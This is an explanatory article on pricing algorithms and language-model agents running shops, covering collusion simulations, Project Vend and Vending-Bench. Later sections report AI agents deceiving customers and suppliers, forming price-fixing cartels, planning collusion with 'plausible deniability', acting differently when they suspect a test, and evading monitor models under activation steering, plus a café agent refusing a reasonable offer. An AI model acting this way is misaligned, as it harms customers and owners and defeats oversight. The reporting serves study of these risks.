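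- Algorithms that went on experimenting at random forever never stayed at the high price in the long run.
- Algorithms whose random experiments faded away sometimes did and sometimes didn't, depending on chance events early on.

A firm might not want the algorithm that experiments forever, since it keeps charging prices even when there is good reason to think they are bad. Douglas and colleagues point out that such algorithms are suboptimal for the firm, whereas those that can end at high prices are the best long-run choice for a seller with no competitors. A firm could therefore pick an algorithm for sound commercial reasons and get high prices as a side effect.

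Work by the economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes suggests a way to prevent this. They compared ordinary Q-learning, which revises its estimate only for the price it charged, with a version that also revises its estimates for the prices it didn't charge. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's summary, the second version brought prices down to the competitive level when the programs were set to maximise only current profit. In the two-price example, this version would calculate after the first period that the low price would have earned 18, and then cut its price. But it needs some way to calculate the profits from prices it didn't charge, such as a model of demand that includes the rival.

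Random variation in sales, or noise, should make such accidents less common in a real market, because two programs that see different random sales will start to make different choices. But according to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), Hansen and colleagues found in 2021 that algorithms ended up experimenting in step when the noise was small enough.

Wu and Zeevi added noisy demand and deliberate price experiments to a market of sellers who ignore their rivals, and prices could still end up high. In three simulations with identical settings, prices ended near the competitive level in one, near the monopoly level in another and between the two in the third. The experiments in these simulations shrank over time. When the sellers kept experimenting at full strength, prices became competitive, but the constant experiments cost them revenue.

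Wu and Zeevi also describe a study by Baek and colleagues in which firms vary their prices at random for an initial period, then rely on a model that leaves out their rivals. Prices in that study could also end up above the competitive level. A short test may therefore push prices down or up, depending on whether the firm's rivals are running their own tests.

Owners probably can't count on this sort of luck. In Wu and Zeevi's model, a seller that takes its rivals' prices into account learns the true demand, earns more than a seller that ignores them, and brings the whole market to the competitive price. Each seller therefore does better by doing so, whatever the others do. When sellers make the switch, customers benefit and the sellers lose any high prices they had reached by accident.

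None of these high prices results from collusion as defined here, since nobody is avoiding price cuts for fear of retaliation, but customers still pay them.

### Learners that can't keep prices high

Computer scientists often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is the difference between what it earned and what the best single price would have earned over the same history. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret shrinks towards zero. This property seems like a good guarantee against accidental collusion, because an algorithm that kept missing profitable price cuts should have high regret.

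But Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, proved that having no regret isn't enough to prevent high prices. In a simple market where customers have to buy from one of two sellers, some pairs of no-regret algorithms reach arbitrarily high prices.

They proved that a different condition is enough. If one price would have earned more than another in almost every period so far, a "domination-avoiding" algorithm learns to almost never charge the worse one. When two such algorithms compete in the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used, they end up charging close to the competitive price nearly all the time. The condition covers several textbook methods, including multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts towards options that have done well.

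The hotel example shows why this works. Suppose rates can range from $40 to $100. A hotel's most profitable rate is (168 + *r*) ÷ 4, where *r* is its rival's rate. Even if the rival charges $100, the best reply is only $67, so $67 always earns more than any higher rate. Both programs learn to stop charging more than $67. The best reply is then never above $58.75, so the programs drop all higher rates, and the next ceiling is about $56.69. The floor rises in the same way, from $40 to $52 to $55, and the floor and ceiling meet at $56.

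The deterministic algorithms in Douglas and colleagues' study fail Nisan and Zerah's condition. In the two-price game, the low price would have earned more in every period, whatever the rival did, but those algorithms charge the high price because they never learn this.

Q-learning fails the domination-avoidance condition for a different reason. A Q-learning program can pass up a price cut that would raise its profit now because it estimates that the cut would lead to a worse situation later. A domination-avoiding program can't do this. Nisan and Zerah compare the difference to the marshmallow test, in which a child who resists eating one marshmallow gets a second one later. They regard the domination-avoiding program's inability to wait as the main limitation of their result.

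An owner who wants the firm to hold its price because it expects rivals to retaliate against a cut should therefore avoid domination-avoiding software. A competition authority might well prefer such software, because it undercuts rivals as reliably as a salesperson on commission does.

### Meeting the same rival again and again

In the standard theory, repeated meetings matter because they make retaliation possible. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tested whether this is why learners that keep meeting charge high prices. They put four pricing programs in a market based on the one from 2020. In some runs each program faced the same rival for all 8,000 rounds, and in others they re-paired the programs at random about every 50 rounds. Each program had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table with a discount factor of 0.95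 set the prices.

Keeping the same rival raised average profits over the whole of training by 27% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels. Profits rose in all 20 comparisons. The researchers registered this test in advance, so it is stronger evidence than most simulation results in this field.

The effect was about as large in the half of the runs where the programs couldn't see their rival's prices. This is evidence against punishment as the explanation, because a program can't punish a price cut it can't see. By the end of training, profits in these runs were higher by 52% of the gap when the rival stayed the same. In the runs with visible prices, the difference had shrunk to 15%, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. They hadn't planned to split the results by whether prices were visible, so this comparison deserves more caution than the main finding.

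Many of these high prices would have been easy to undercut at a profit. When each program kept the same rival and couldn't see its prices, a price cut would have raised profit immediately and drawn no response about 80% of the time.

One possible explanation is that two programs that compete repeatedly learn from the same events. If one tries a high price, the other has an unusually good period and raises its estimate for whatever price it was charging. Their estimates then drift upwards together without either program reacting to the other. Arslan and colleagues made a series of predictions based on this idea, and only about half held.

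Having a single rival may also matter more than having a lasting relationship. In a follow-up with an ordinary Q-learning program, one permanent rival raised profits by 23% of the gap, and about three permanent rivals raised them by 5%, a difference that could have been chance.

The study also raises a doubt about the usual test for punishment. When a rival cuts its price, a firm's most profitable reply is normally to cut as well, even if the firm cares only about the current period. Arslan and colleagues estimated that this ordinary reaction accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment in their runs with visible prices. After they subtracted it, their test of whether a permanent rival led to more punishment was inconclusive. A rival's price cut after a forced one is therefore weaker evidence of learned retaliation than it seems, but Calvano and colleagues' finding that the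 forced cut usually loses money still holds whether or not the rival's cut is retaliation.

### What the discount factor controls

If a learner has good estimates of what happens after each price, it will undercut its rival when its discount factor is 0, but a high enough factor will make it keep its price up if the rival would retaliate against a cut. To that extent, a learner can be as short-sighted as an employee, and the owner can correct this by raising the discount factor.

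A discount factor means little without the length of a period. At 0.95 a period, a program that reprices every hour counts a dollar of profit a day from now as 29 cents, and a dollar a week from now as less than 0.02 cents. In calendar time, it discounts future profit far more steeply than a salesperson does. Holding its price can still be worthwhile if rivals react within the hour, but losing an annoyed customer next month will have almost no effect on its decision. Frick calculates that even a factor of 0.99 per half-hour gives next year's profit a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁷. Partly for this reason, his algorithms have no discount factor and maximise average profit per period instead.

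The discount factor also affects how fast a Q-learning program learns. Calvano and colleagues explain that the weight of new information in its estimates is roughly α(1 − δ). With a learning rate of 0.15, the weight is 0.15 for a completely short-sighted program and 0.0075 for one with a discount factor of 0.95. They think this is why profits in their experiment rose slightly again when the discount factor fell below 0.35, which the theory of collusion does not predict.

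*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) reports a larger effect of this sort. It studies Q-learning programs that have no memory of past prices and so can't punish rivals for cutting theirs. If the programs keep experimenting, prices eventually fall to the competitive level, but the time this takes rises faster than exponentially with the discount factor. A high discount factor can therefore keep prices up for a very long time without any threat of retaliation. Calvano and colleagues found only modest extra profits when they removed their programs' memory, so the size of the effect must depend on the market and the settings.

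If lowering the discount factor brings prices down in an experiment, that can't prove that the more patient programs kept prices high to avoid a price war. They may have been slower to learn that cutting prices was profitable.

A pricing program's behavior also depends on things the discount factor doesn't determine, such as whether the reward is profit or revenue, which prices the program has tried, whether its rival was experimenting at the same moment, and the settings of the rival's program. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) found that high profits for every firm were hard to obtain with standard Q-learning when the programs' settings differed. Competitors who choose their software independently have no particular reason to choose the same settings.

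If pricing software charges too little, its owner should therefore check the reward and the length of the tests before concluding that the program is short-sighted. Nor can the owner assume that software charging a high price is giving weight to future profits, because it may never have learned that a lower price would be profitable.

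## Do language-model pricing agents pursue the objective they are given?

A Q-learning program's code multiplies future profit by a discount factor. A language-model agent only reads the discount factor in its instructions, and nothing forces it to use the number in a calculation. An owner who writes "maximise long-run profit" can't assume that the agent will do that, and has to judge from the prices it sets whether it does.

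### How a round works

The most direct test is *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by Jussi Keppo and colleagues, which varies an agent's patience by changing only its instructions. Two agents sell competing products for up to 1,000 rounds. Both run on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Each agent's prompt contains an instruction to maximise discounted profit, its unit cost ($1) and its discount factor. As in the set-up described earlier, the agent's only memory is its latest plan and a market record of up to 100 rounds, both included in the prompt. The record shows both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profit. The agent replies with a price, a reason for it, and a new plan.

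The agents don't see the demand formula, which comes from the 2020 Q-learning experiment by Calvano and colleagues. If the two sellers charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of customers who buy from the first is

E(*p*₁) ÷ (E(*p*₁) + E(*p*₂) + 1), where E(*p*) = e^((2 − *p*) ÷ 0.25)

The 1 represents customers who buy nothing. At the competitive price of about $1.47, each seller earns $22.30 per 100 potential customers. At the monopoly price of about $1.92, each earns $33.75. (Profits in the rest of this section are also per 100 potential customers. Where a study reports only prices, the profit figures come from putting its average prices into this formula.)

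Keppo and colleagues first checked that the model could price competently. When they gave it the demand formula, it came within 5% of the right answer in 88 of 100 two-seller problems and 96 of 100 monopoly problems. With the formula hidden and no competitor, an agent got within 1% of the best price in 224 rounds. Poor arithmetic is therefore unlikely to explain any poor performance against a competitor.

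### Changing only the stated patience

Keppo and colleagues ran each pairing 10 times. They ended a run once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

| Pairing | Discount factors | Average price | Compared with the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 0.95 and 0.95 | $1.80 | 22% higher |
| One of each | 0.95 and 0 | $1.62 | 10% higher |
| Two myopic agents | 0 and 0 | $1.47 | About the same |

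The results varied little from run to run and fit the theory of collusion. At $1.80, each seller earns about $32.70 per round. Either could earn about $36.40 for one round by cutting its price to $1.61. If the other seller then charged the competitive price forever, the threshold discount factor under the condition given earlier would be (36.40 − 32.70) ÷ (36.40 − 22.30), or about 0.26. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 should therefore keep its price at $1.80, and one with a factor of 0 should undercut.

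The same theory implies that an agent with a discount factor of 0.3 could hold the price as well as one with 0.95. The reported pairings use only 0 and 0.95, so they can't show whether the agents use the number or just respond to a hint about whether the future matters. A test with factors of 0.2 and 0.3 would be more informative.

In the mixed run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent settled at about $1.65 and the myopic one at about $1.60. The myopic agent would have earned the most against a price of $1.65 by charging about $1.55, so its price was roughly five cents too high. This reduced its profit by only about 1%, so it had little reason to correct the price.

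These prices also show which instruction an owner should prefer. The table gives the profit of the firm whose agent appears on the left.

| | Rival's agent is patient | Rival's agent is myopic |
|---|---|---|
| Own agent is patient | $32.70 | $26.40 |
| Own agent is myopic | $29.80 | $22.30 |

The owner earns more with a patient agent in both columns, so an owner choosing between these two instructions has no temptation to undercut. The CMA had doubted that automation would help a firm resist that temptation. However, the mixed figures come from a single run, and a firm could write many other instructions.

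The results were more extreme when Keppo and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs per pairing. Two patient agents averaged $2.31 and two myopic agents $1.05. The patient agents again charged more, as expected, but neither pair came close to maximising profit. At $2.31, which is above the monopoly price, each seller earns about $23.90, hardly more than under competition. At $1.05, each earns about $2.30, although either could have made about $7.90 by raising its price to $1.33. An agent that cared only about the current round's profit would have charged more, so the myopic agents priced more like a salesperson seeking volume than an impatient owner.

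### Two wordings of the same objective

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran the best-known experiment on how wording affects pricing agents, which Abdullah Garra describes and replicates in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. They told GPT-4 agents that their top priority was the user's long-run profit, then added one of two endings to the prompt. In both, they encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. In one, they warned it not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the other, they allowed risky or aggressive experiments and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

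Neither ending mentions collusion or retaliation, and neither changes the objective. Fish and co-authors ran 21 simulations of 300 rounds with each ending. Final prices were above the competitive level with both, but they were much higher with the profitability ending, sometimes above the monopoly price.

The reminder that low prices sell more gave the agents no new information, because agents with the profitability ending already understood this. The two endings seem to have directed the agents' attention to different things. Their plans were more often about maintaining prices and avoiding price wars with the profitability ending, and more often about undercutting and experiments with the other.

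The instruction "maximise long-run profit" leaves open what period counts as the long run, how much money the agent may lose on experiments, and whether it should risk a price war to win customers. A new employee would fill these gaps from experience or by asking the boss, but a language model fills them with tendencies it acquired in training, which the firm didn't choose and may not know about. An apparently harmless sentence in the prompt can then change which of these tendencies guides its pricing.

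Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profitability ending, 76% of runs finished above the competitive price, compared with 29% with the undercutting ending. Prices were generally further from the monopoly level than with GPT-4. In the seven runs per ending that served as the baseline for further tests, prices averaged $1.73 with the profitability ending and $1.40 with the undercutting ending. Each seller would earn about $31 at the higher price and $19 at the lower one, a difference of more than 60%.

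Garra then tested three ways in which a regulator might bring prices down, again with seven runs per ending:

- A warning in the prompt told the agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties.
- A hidden penalty reduced the profit figure that each agent saw. It equalled the chance of detection multiplied by a running total of past overcharges, in which older ones counted for less.
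- A third seller entered the market and charged random prices close to $1.47.

| Intervention | Price with the profitability ending | Price with the undercutting ending | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 |
| Hidden penalty | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 |
| Third seller | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.39 |

The hidden penalty is the most interesting of these for an owner. Nobody told the agents about it, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had noticed it. They still priced differently when the reported profits changed, and the gap between the two endings shrank from 33 cents to 8. Seven runs are too few to establish that the remaining gap is due to chance. A firm could use the same method, for example by deducting an estimate of future lost business from the profit figures it shows its agent.

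### Telling an agent to avoid collusion

Some instructions backfire. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports 20 runs for each of many prompts, mostly with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller relative of the model in Keppo and colleagues' main experiment. Its market has the same costs and demand as theirs. The next table compares the results of telling this model and two others to avoid collusion while still maximising profit. The GPT-5-mini figures are for Keppo and colleagues' two patient agents, whose prompt was worded differently.

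| Model | Price without the instruction | Price with it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | $1.67 | $1.90 |
| GPT-5-mini | $2.31 | $1.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.55 | $1.47 |

Only GPT-5.4 competed normally, which is presumably what a lawyer for the firm would want. GPT-5-mini gave up almost all of its profit. The small DeepSeek model charged customers more, but its own profit fell from $27.36 to $24.44.

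The 95% confidence intervals for the small model's results overlap, so this single comparison is uncertain. But when the researchers added Wikipedia's description of a cartel to the prompt, the average price rose further, to $2.07, and the price intervals no longer overlapped. According to the paper, the extra text made the small model less rational. GPT-5.4 handled the same additions without trouble, which supports this explanation.

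The small model also failed at simpler objectives. It sold fewer units when told to maximise demand (about 36 per round) than when told to maximise profit (44).

Another test replaced words such as "price" and "profit" with letters and asked the model to maximise Y by choosing X. The problem was the same, but the average price rose to $2.83, close to the permitted maximum of $2.89, and profit fell to about $7. The small model had apparently been relying on what it learned in training about how prices and profits behave. That training may lead it to fill gaps in its instructions in ways the firm doesn't want, but the model prices badly when it can't draw on it.

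### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

Pricing agents explain their choices in plain English, often using textbook economic reasoning. In Keppo and colleagues' mixed pairing, the myopic agent wrote that if its opponent raised its price, it would consider "setting a price slightly below the opponent's to maintain competitiveness", as one would expect from an agent that gives no weight to the future.

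In one run, a patient agent priced slightly below its opponent and said it was doing so to avoid a price war. In a different run, another agent made much the same move but gave the opposite reason. Keppo and colleagues treat such statements as suggestive and don't claim that they reveal how the model reached its price.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports a stronger test. Researchers recorded the small DeepSeek model's internal activity at 50 moments that led towards higher joint profits and 50 that led towards lower ones, then calculated the average difference between the two sets. While the model was writing its reasoning, they added or subtracted a multiple of that difference inside the network, a technique called activation steering.

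Steering moved the average price from $1.49 at one extreme to $1.77 at the other. A second copy of the model read the agent's reasoning and estimated the chance that the agent was colluding, but its average estimate stayed between 32% and 34% throughout. A panel of seven models did no better at detecting the change. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, rated the agents as less likely to be colluding as their profits rose.

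Steering is an artificial intervention, so the reasoning of an unsteered agent may be more informative. When the researchers explicitly told agents to collude, the reader's average suspicion score rose from 3.4 to about 6.4 out of 10.

An agent's written plans can affect its prices, because it reads its saved plan before setting the next price. In an experiment that Garra recounts, Fish and co-authors rewound finished simulations, replaced an agent's saved plan with text expressing concern about a price war, and ran the simulations again, and prices rose. This doesn't show that the reason an agent gives for a price is the real one. An owner who wants to know whether an agent is maximising profit will learn more by calculating what other prices would have earned than by reading its notes.

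### What the agent can see

The firm also decides what data the agent receives and how often the agent sets a price. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that these choices can matter as much as the prompt.

The researchers started with agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and set up much like those of Fish and co-authors. Each agent chose a price every round after reading the full recent history, including its rival's prices. In the same simulated market as before, prices ended close to the monopoly level. The researchers then changed one setting at a time and ran each version five times. Asking the agent for probabilities over 21 prices instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the gap between the actual and competitive prices.

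Combining all these changes, and consulting the model only once every 50 rounds, brought prices down to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A firm's engineer might choose this set-up just to make fewer calls to an expensive model, and could lower the firm's prices as a result without changing the stated objective.

The agents' notes also changed, with 96–99% discussing the rival when agents saw full histories and rival prices, but only 3–6% when they saw summaries and rival prices were hidden. Bichler and colleagues could also imitate the agents' pricing in one of the summary-based set-ups with a simple rule that has no model of the rival. The rule mostly repeats its recent prices, favours those that have recently been profitable, and rarely tries much higher ones. An agent that prices this way may keep its price low because it seldom tests a high one, even if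 it is instructed to pursue long-run profit.

Keppo and colleagues also found that prices depended on the number of agents and whether they could see each other's past prices. When one of two patient agents could not see its rival's price history, the average price fell from $1.80 to $1.58. With three patient agents who could all see each other's prices, the average was $2.00, exactly the monopoly price for three sellers under the demand formula. With five, prices never settled, and the lowest price in the final round averaged $1.51. Keppo and colleagues describe this as 3% above the competitive price, but they use the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price for five sellers would be about $1.31, which makes the average lowest price about 15% above the competitive level.

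Bichler and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in these experiments, in a harsher market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Unit cost was 0.10 and customers would pay at most 0.36. One agent saw the full history and the other a summary, and both could see their rival's prices. With the model's reasoning turned off, both agents charged 0.36 in almost every round and split the profit equally. With reasoning on, the market price was still 0.34 in the last 100 rounds, but the agent with the full history took 96% of the profit. The other agent earned its owner almost nothing, although it had the same objective. Each result comes from a single run, so these outcomes are possible but may not be typical.

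### Does the agent follow the instruction or its training?

In both language models that Keppo and colleagues tested, pairs of agents told to be patient charged more than pairs told to be short-sighted. Their main results suggest that an agent prices according to the time horizon in its instructions. If so, a firm could correct short-sighted pricing by editing one line of the prompt.

The other possibility is that prices depend largely on wording and training that the firm didn't knowingly choose. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, raising both agents' discount factor from 0 to 0.95 raised the price by 33 cents. In Garra's, swapping one harmless-looking prompt ending for another also changed the price by 33 cents. The experiments used different models, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the results suggest that accidental wording can matter as much as the stated objective.

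The evidence best supports a limited version of the first reading. Telling an agent how patient to be tends to move its prices in the right direction, but how far they move depends on the model, the rest of the prompt and the available data. GPT-5-mini's prices show that an agent can respond strongly to an instruction and still carry it out badly.

All these studies take their main market, or at least its demand formula, from a well-known paper, so the models may have seen its benchmark prices in training. Garra's results are evidence against the models simply recalling those prices, because multiplying all the prices by 3.2 or 10 made no significant difference to how far final prices were from the competitive level.

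### Training the objective into the model

If prompts are unreliable, a firm could instead fine-tune the model, which means training it on examples of the behaviour the firm wants. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They calculated the best moves in simple economic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, for a player that cares only about its own payoff and for one that also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They then trained a separate version of the model on each player's moves.

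They then tested the two fine-tuned versions and the original model in a repeated pricing game with two sellers, using prompts that either implicitly encouraged collusion or emphasised competition.

| Version of GPT-4o | Price with the collusive prompt | Price with the competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Near the monopoly price | Slightly above the competitive price |
| Self-interested | Moderately above the competitive price | At the competitive price |
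| Moral | Above the competitive price, but the lowest of the three | Well below the competitive price |

Switching between the two prompts changed the original model's prices the most and the moral version's the least. Fine-tuning therefore made the agents less sensitive to wording, which a firm needs when its instructions are incomplete.

Training the model to be self-interested didn't necessarily make it better at earning money for its owner. With the collusive prompt, the self-interested version charged less than the original model, and two sellers who both charge less than the monopoly price earn less the further below it they go. This is possibly because the training games were one-off encounters. A self-interested player in a single prisoner's dilemma has no later rounds to consider, so the training may have taught the model to take the immediate gain. An owner who wants a patient agent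 would probably need to include training examples in which a rival can retaliate later.

The moral version was probably the best of the three for customers but probably the worst for an owner, because with the competitive prompt it charged less than even a seller who cared only about today's profit would charge.

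## What happened when AI agents ran shops?

Those simulated markets used a formula to represent customers, so nobody could ask for a discount. In spring 2025, Anthropic had its language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, setting prices for customers who could ask for discounts. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

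In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge, and answered customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It was instructed to "generate profits" by stocking popular products, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The shop lost money. The agent gave many discount codes to customers who asked for them on Slack, then let other people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who, according to one of them, made up about 99% of its customers. At that discount, an item the shop buys for $3 and lists at $4 earns no profit. When the employee questioned the policy, the agent replied that the employee had made an excellent point. It later announced that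 it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The tungsten cube had started a craze for metal cubes, and the agent priced them without checking what they would cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large number of these cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

Some of the agent's mistakes didn't favour the customer. One person offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. The agent also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free. A salesperson eager to please would have ordered the Irn-Bru, so some of the shop's losses came from bad management.

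### Why did the agent give so much away?

The agent earned no commission, so it had no financial reason to discount. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests. Such training teaches a model to help whoever is writing to it, which in a shop is the customer. The owner's wishes appear only in the instructions.

Other explanations fit some of the mistakes better. The agent may have sold cubes below cost because it didn't have the cost available when it set the price. Weak memory could explain why it brought back the discount codes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once and it had to rely on notes. But the agent could have refused the first discounts without remembering past sales.

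Customers also manipulated the agent. Anthropic's employees tried to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, which most shoppers wouldn't do. But it refused when they asked for sensitive items or instructions for making harmful substances, so manipulation worked where the agent's training had not prepared it to refuse.

A second phase helps to separate these explanations. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a shop run by Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now always see what it had paid for its stock. It also had customer records, better web search and a way to collect payment before ordering. Anthropic told it to use its research tools to check the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting either.

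Prices tended to go up and waits got longer. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, even though the business had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic considers the procedure one of the most effective changes, which suggests that missing information caused much of the below-cost selling. Newer models were introduced over the same period and may also have helped.

The shopkeeper agent also got a boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and required the shopkeeper to get approval for financial decisions. In one message, Cash set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and banned prices with margins below 50%.

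After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled. Suppose an item costs the shop $6 and sells for $10. A 20% discount still leaves a profit of $2, but a full refund to a customer who keeps the item loses $6. Anthropic thinks the business may have begun to make money despite having Cash as its new boss.

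Cash's leniency more likely came from its training than from a financial incentive. It ran on the same underlying model as the agent it supervised, so the two had the same training, and Anthropic notes that they had many of the same blind spots. Cash had a quarterly sales target, as many human managers do, but no pay depended on meeting it. Missing cost data can't explain the refunds, because a refunded sale clearly brings in nothing.

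Anthropic said better prompts eventually reduced the unwise discounts, though its employees had also begun to tire of asking for them. When Anthropic let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test both versions of the shop, the reporters talked an agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

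The below-cost sales were mostly not agency slack, because they became much rarer once the agent had better information. The refunds and giveaways were closer to it. Training had left the agent with a lasting tendency to take the customer's side against the owner, though it had no interests of its own in the sense that an employee has. Executives at ADM had complained of the same tendency in their sales representatives. An owner can't correct it in an AI agent by changing how the agent is paid, because the agent isn't paid.

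### Agents that do whatever it takes

Andon Labs also runs a simulated vending business, in which several newer Claude models have made the opposite mistake. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs one machine for a simulated year and must cope with hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Its score is its year-end money balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

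The agent's instructions are to "do whatever it takes" to maximise that balance. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average. This was a record at the time, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478, but only about 13% of the human estimate.

Some of the money came from deception. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the agent told a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't. It also told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month, only from that supplier. It had also bought from competitors, but the supplier cut its price by 40% in response to the claim, according to Claude World, a fan site. In its end-of-year review, the agent listed "refund avoidance" as a successful strategy, whereas the office shopkeeper had given refunds far too freely.

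In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model, quotes a version of the prompt that threatened to shut down agents that earned too little. Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing cartel.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a later model that agreed to fix prices and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price. In theory, this explicit collusion should have collapsed, because the competition ends after a year and nobody can punish a price cut on the last day.

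In June 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Fable 5 against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that over five runs, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two models equally likely to form cartels would show a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

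In one run, Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run, it considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price.

Despite this, Fable 5 made less profit than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. One possible reason is that an agent outside a cartel can profit from it by charging slightly less than its members, particularly in the Arena, where customers almost always choose the cheapest option.

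An agent can also undercut a cartel that it proposed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an August test of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it. The CMA doubted that automation would remove this temptation to undercut. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

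The models might behave better in a real business, because some of them showed signs of knowing they were in a simulation. Opus 4.8 noted that the simulation allowed agents to coordinate prices by message, and Fable 5 considered withholding a refund because the customer wasn't real. In his conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson (2026) called this a big caveat. The company now copies a real business's history into a simulation, so agents have less reason to suspect a test. Petersson described using this method to see which models would play an offensive song on the radio. It could also show how often a model gives in to a customer who haggles.

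### Putting an owner's wishes into words

The office shop and the simulation differed in their models, instructions and customers, so comparing them can't show why one agent was too soft and another too ruthless. Comparing models on the same benchmark is more informative. According to Petersson, Anthropic removed a part of Opus 4.8's training that was meant to teach business skills. Andon Labs found no deception by this model beyond its price-fixing, but the model traded poorly. It paid suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did and sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. A firm that switches models may therefore change how its agent bargains, even if the instructions stay the same.

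The missing training may not fully explain Opus 4.8's poor results. The model did much better when Andon Labs reduced the amount of reasoning it wrote. The company hypothesizes that long reasoning used up the space available for the agent's history, so the agent had to condense that history more often and forgot more. But giving agents more space may not be enough. The Decoder reported that agents in the original Vending-Bench study lost track of their orders and went into unproductive loops regardless of how much text they could read at once.

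Instructions that leave out trade-offs can also cause trouble. In April 2026, Andon Labs put Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that its instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. These instructions did not specify how much profit the owner would give up for friendliness. Petersson recalled that when a customer asked for a 99% discount, the agent agreed. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, partly on set-up costs and partly on needless supplies such as 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon Labs employee blamed the over-ordering on the agent's limited memory, but that is unlikely to explain the discount.

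Partly because of such discounts, Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, which proved much harder to manipulate. Petersson thought it sometimes went too far. For example, it refused when an influencer offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free. If the free item cost the café $2 and each new customer brought in $4 of profit, one extra customer would have covered the cost, though it is unknown whether the offer would have attracted any. Results seemed to improve under GPT-5.5, but Petersson cautioned that Gemini had run the café during the unusual publicity of the café's launch, which makes the two hard to compare.

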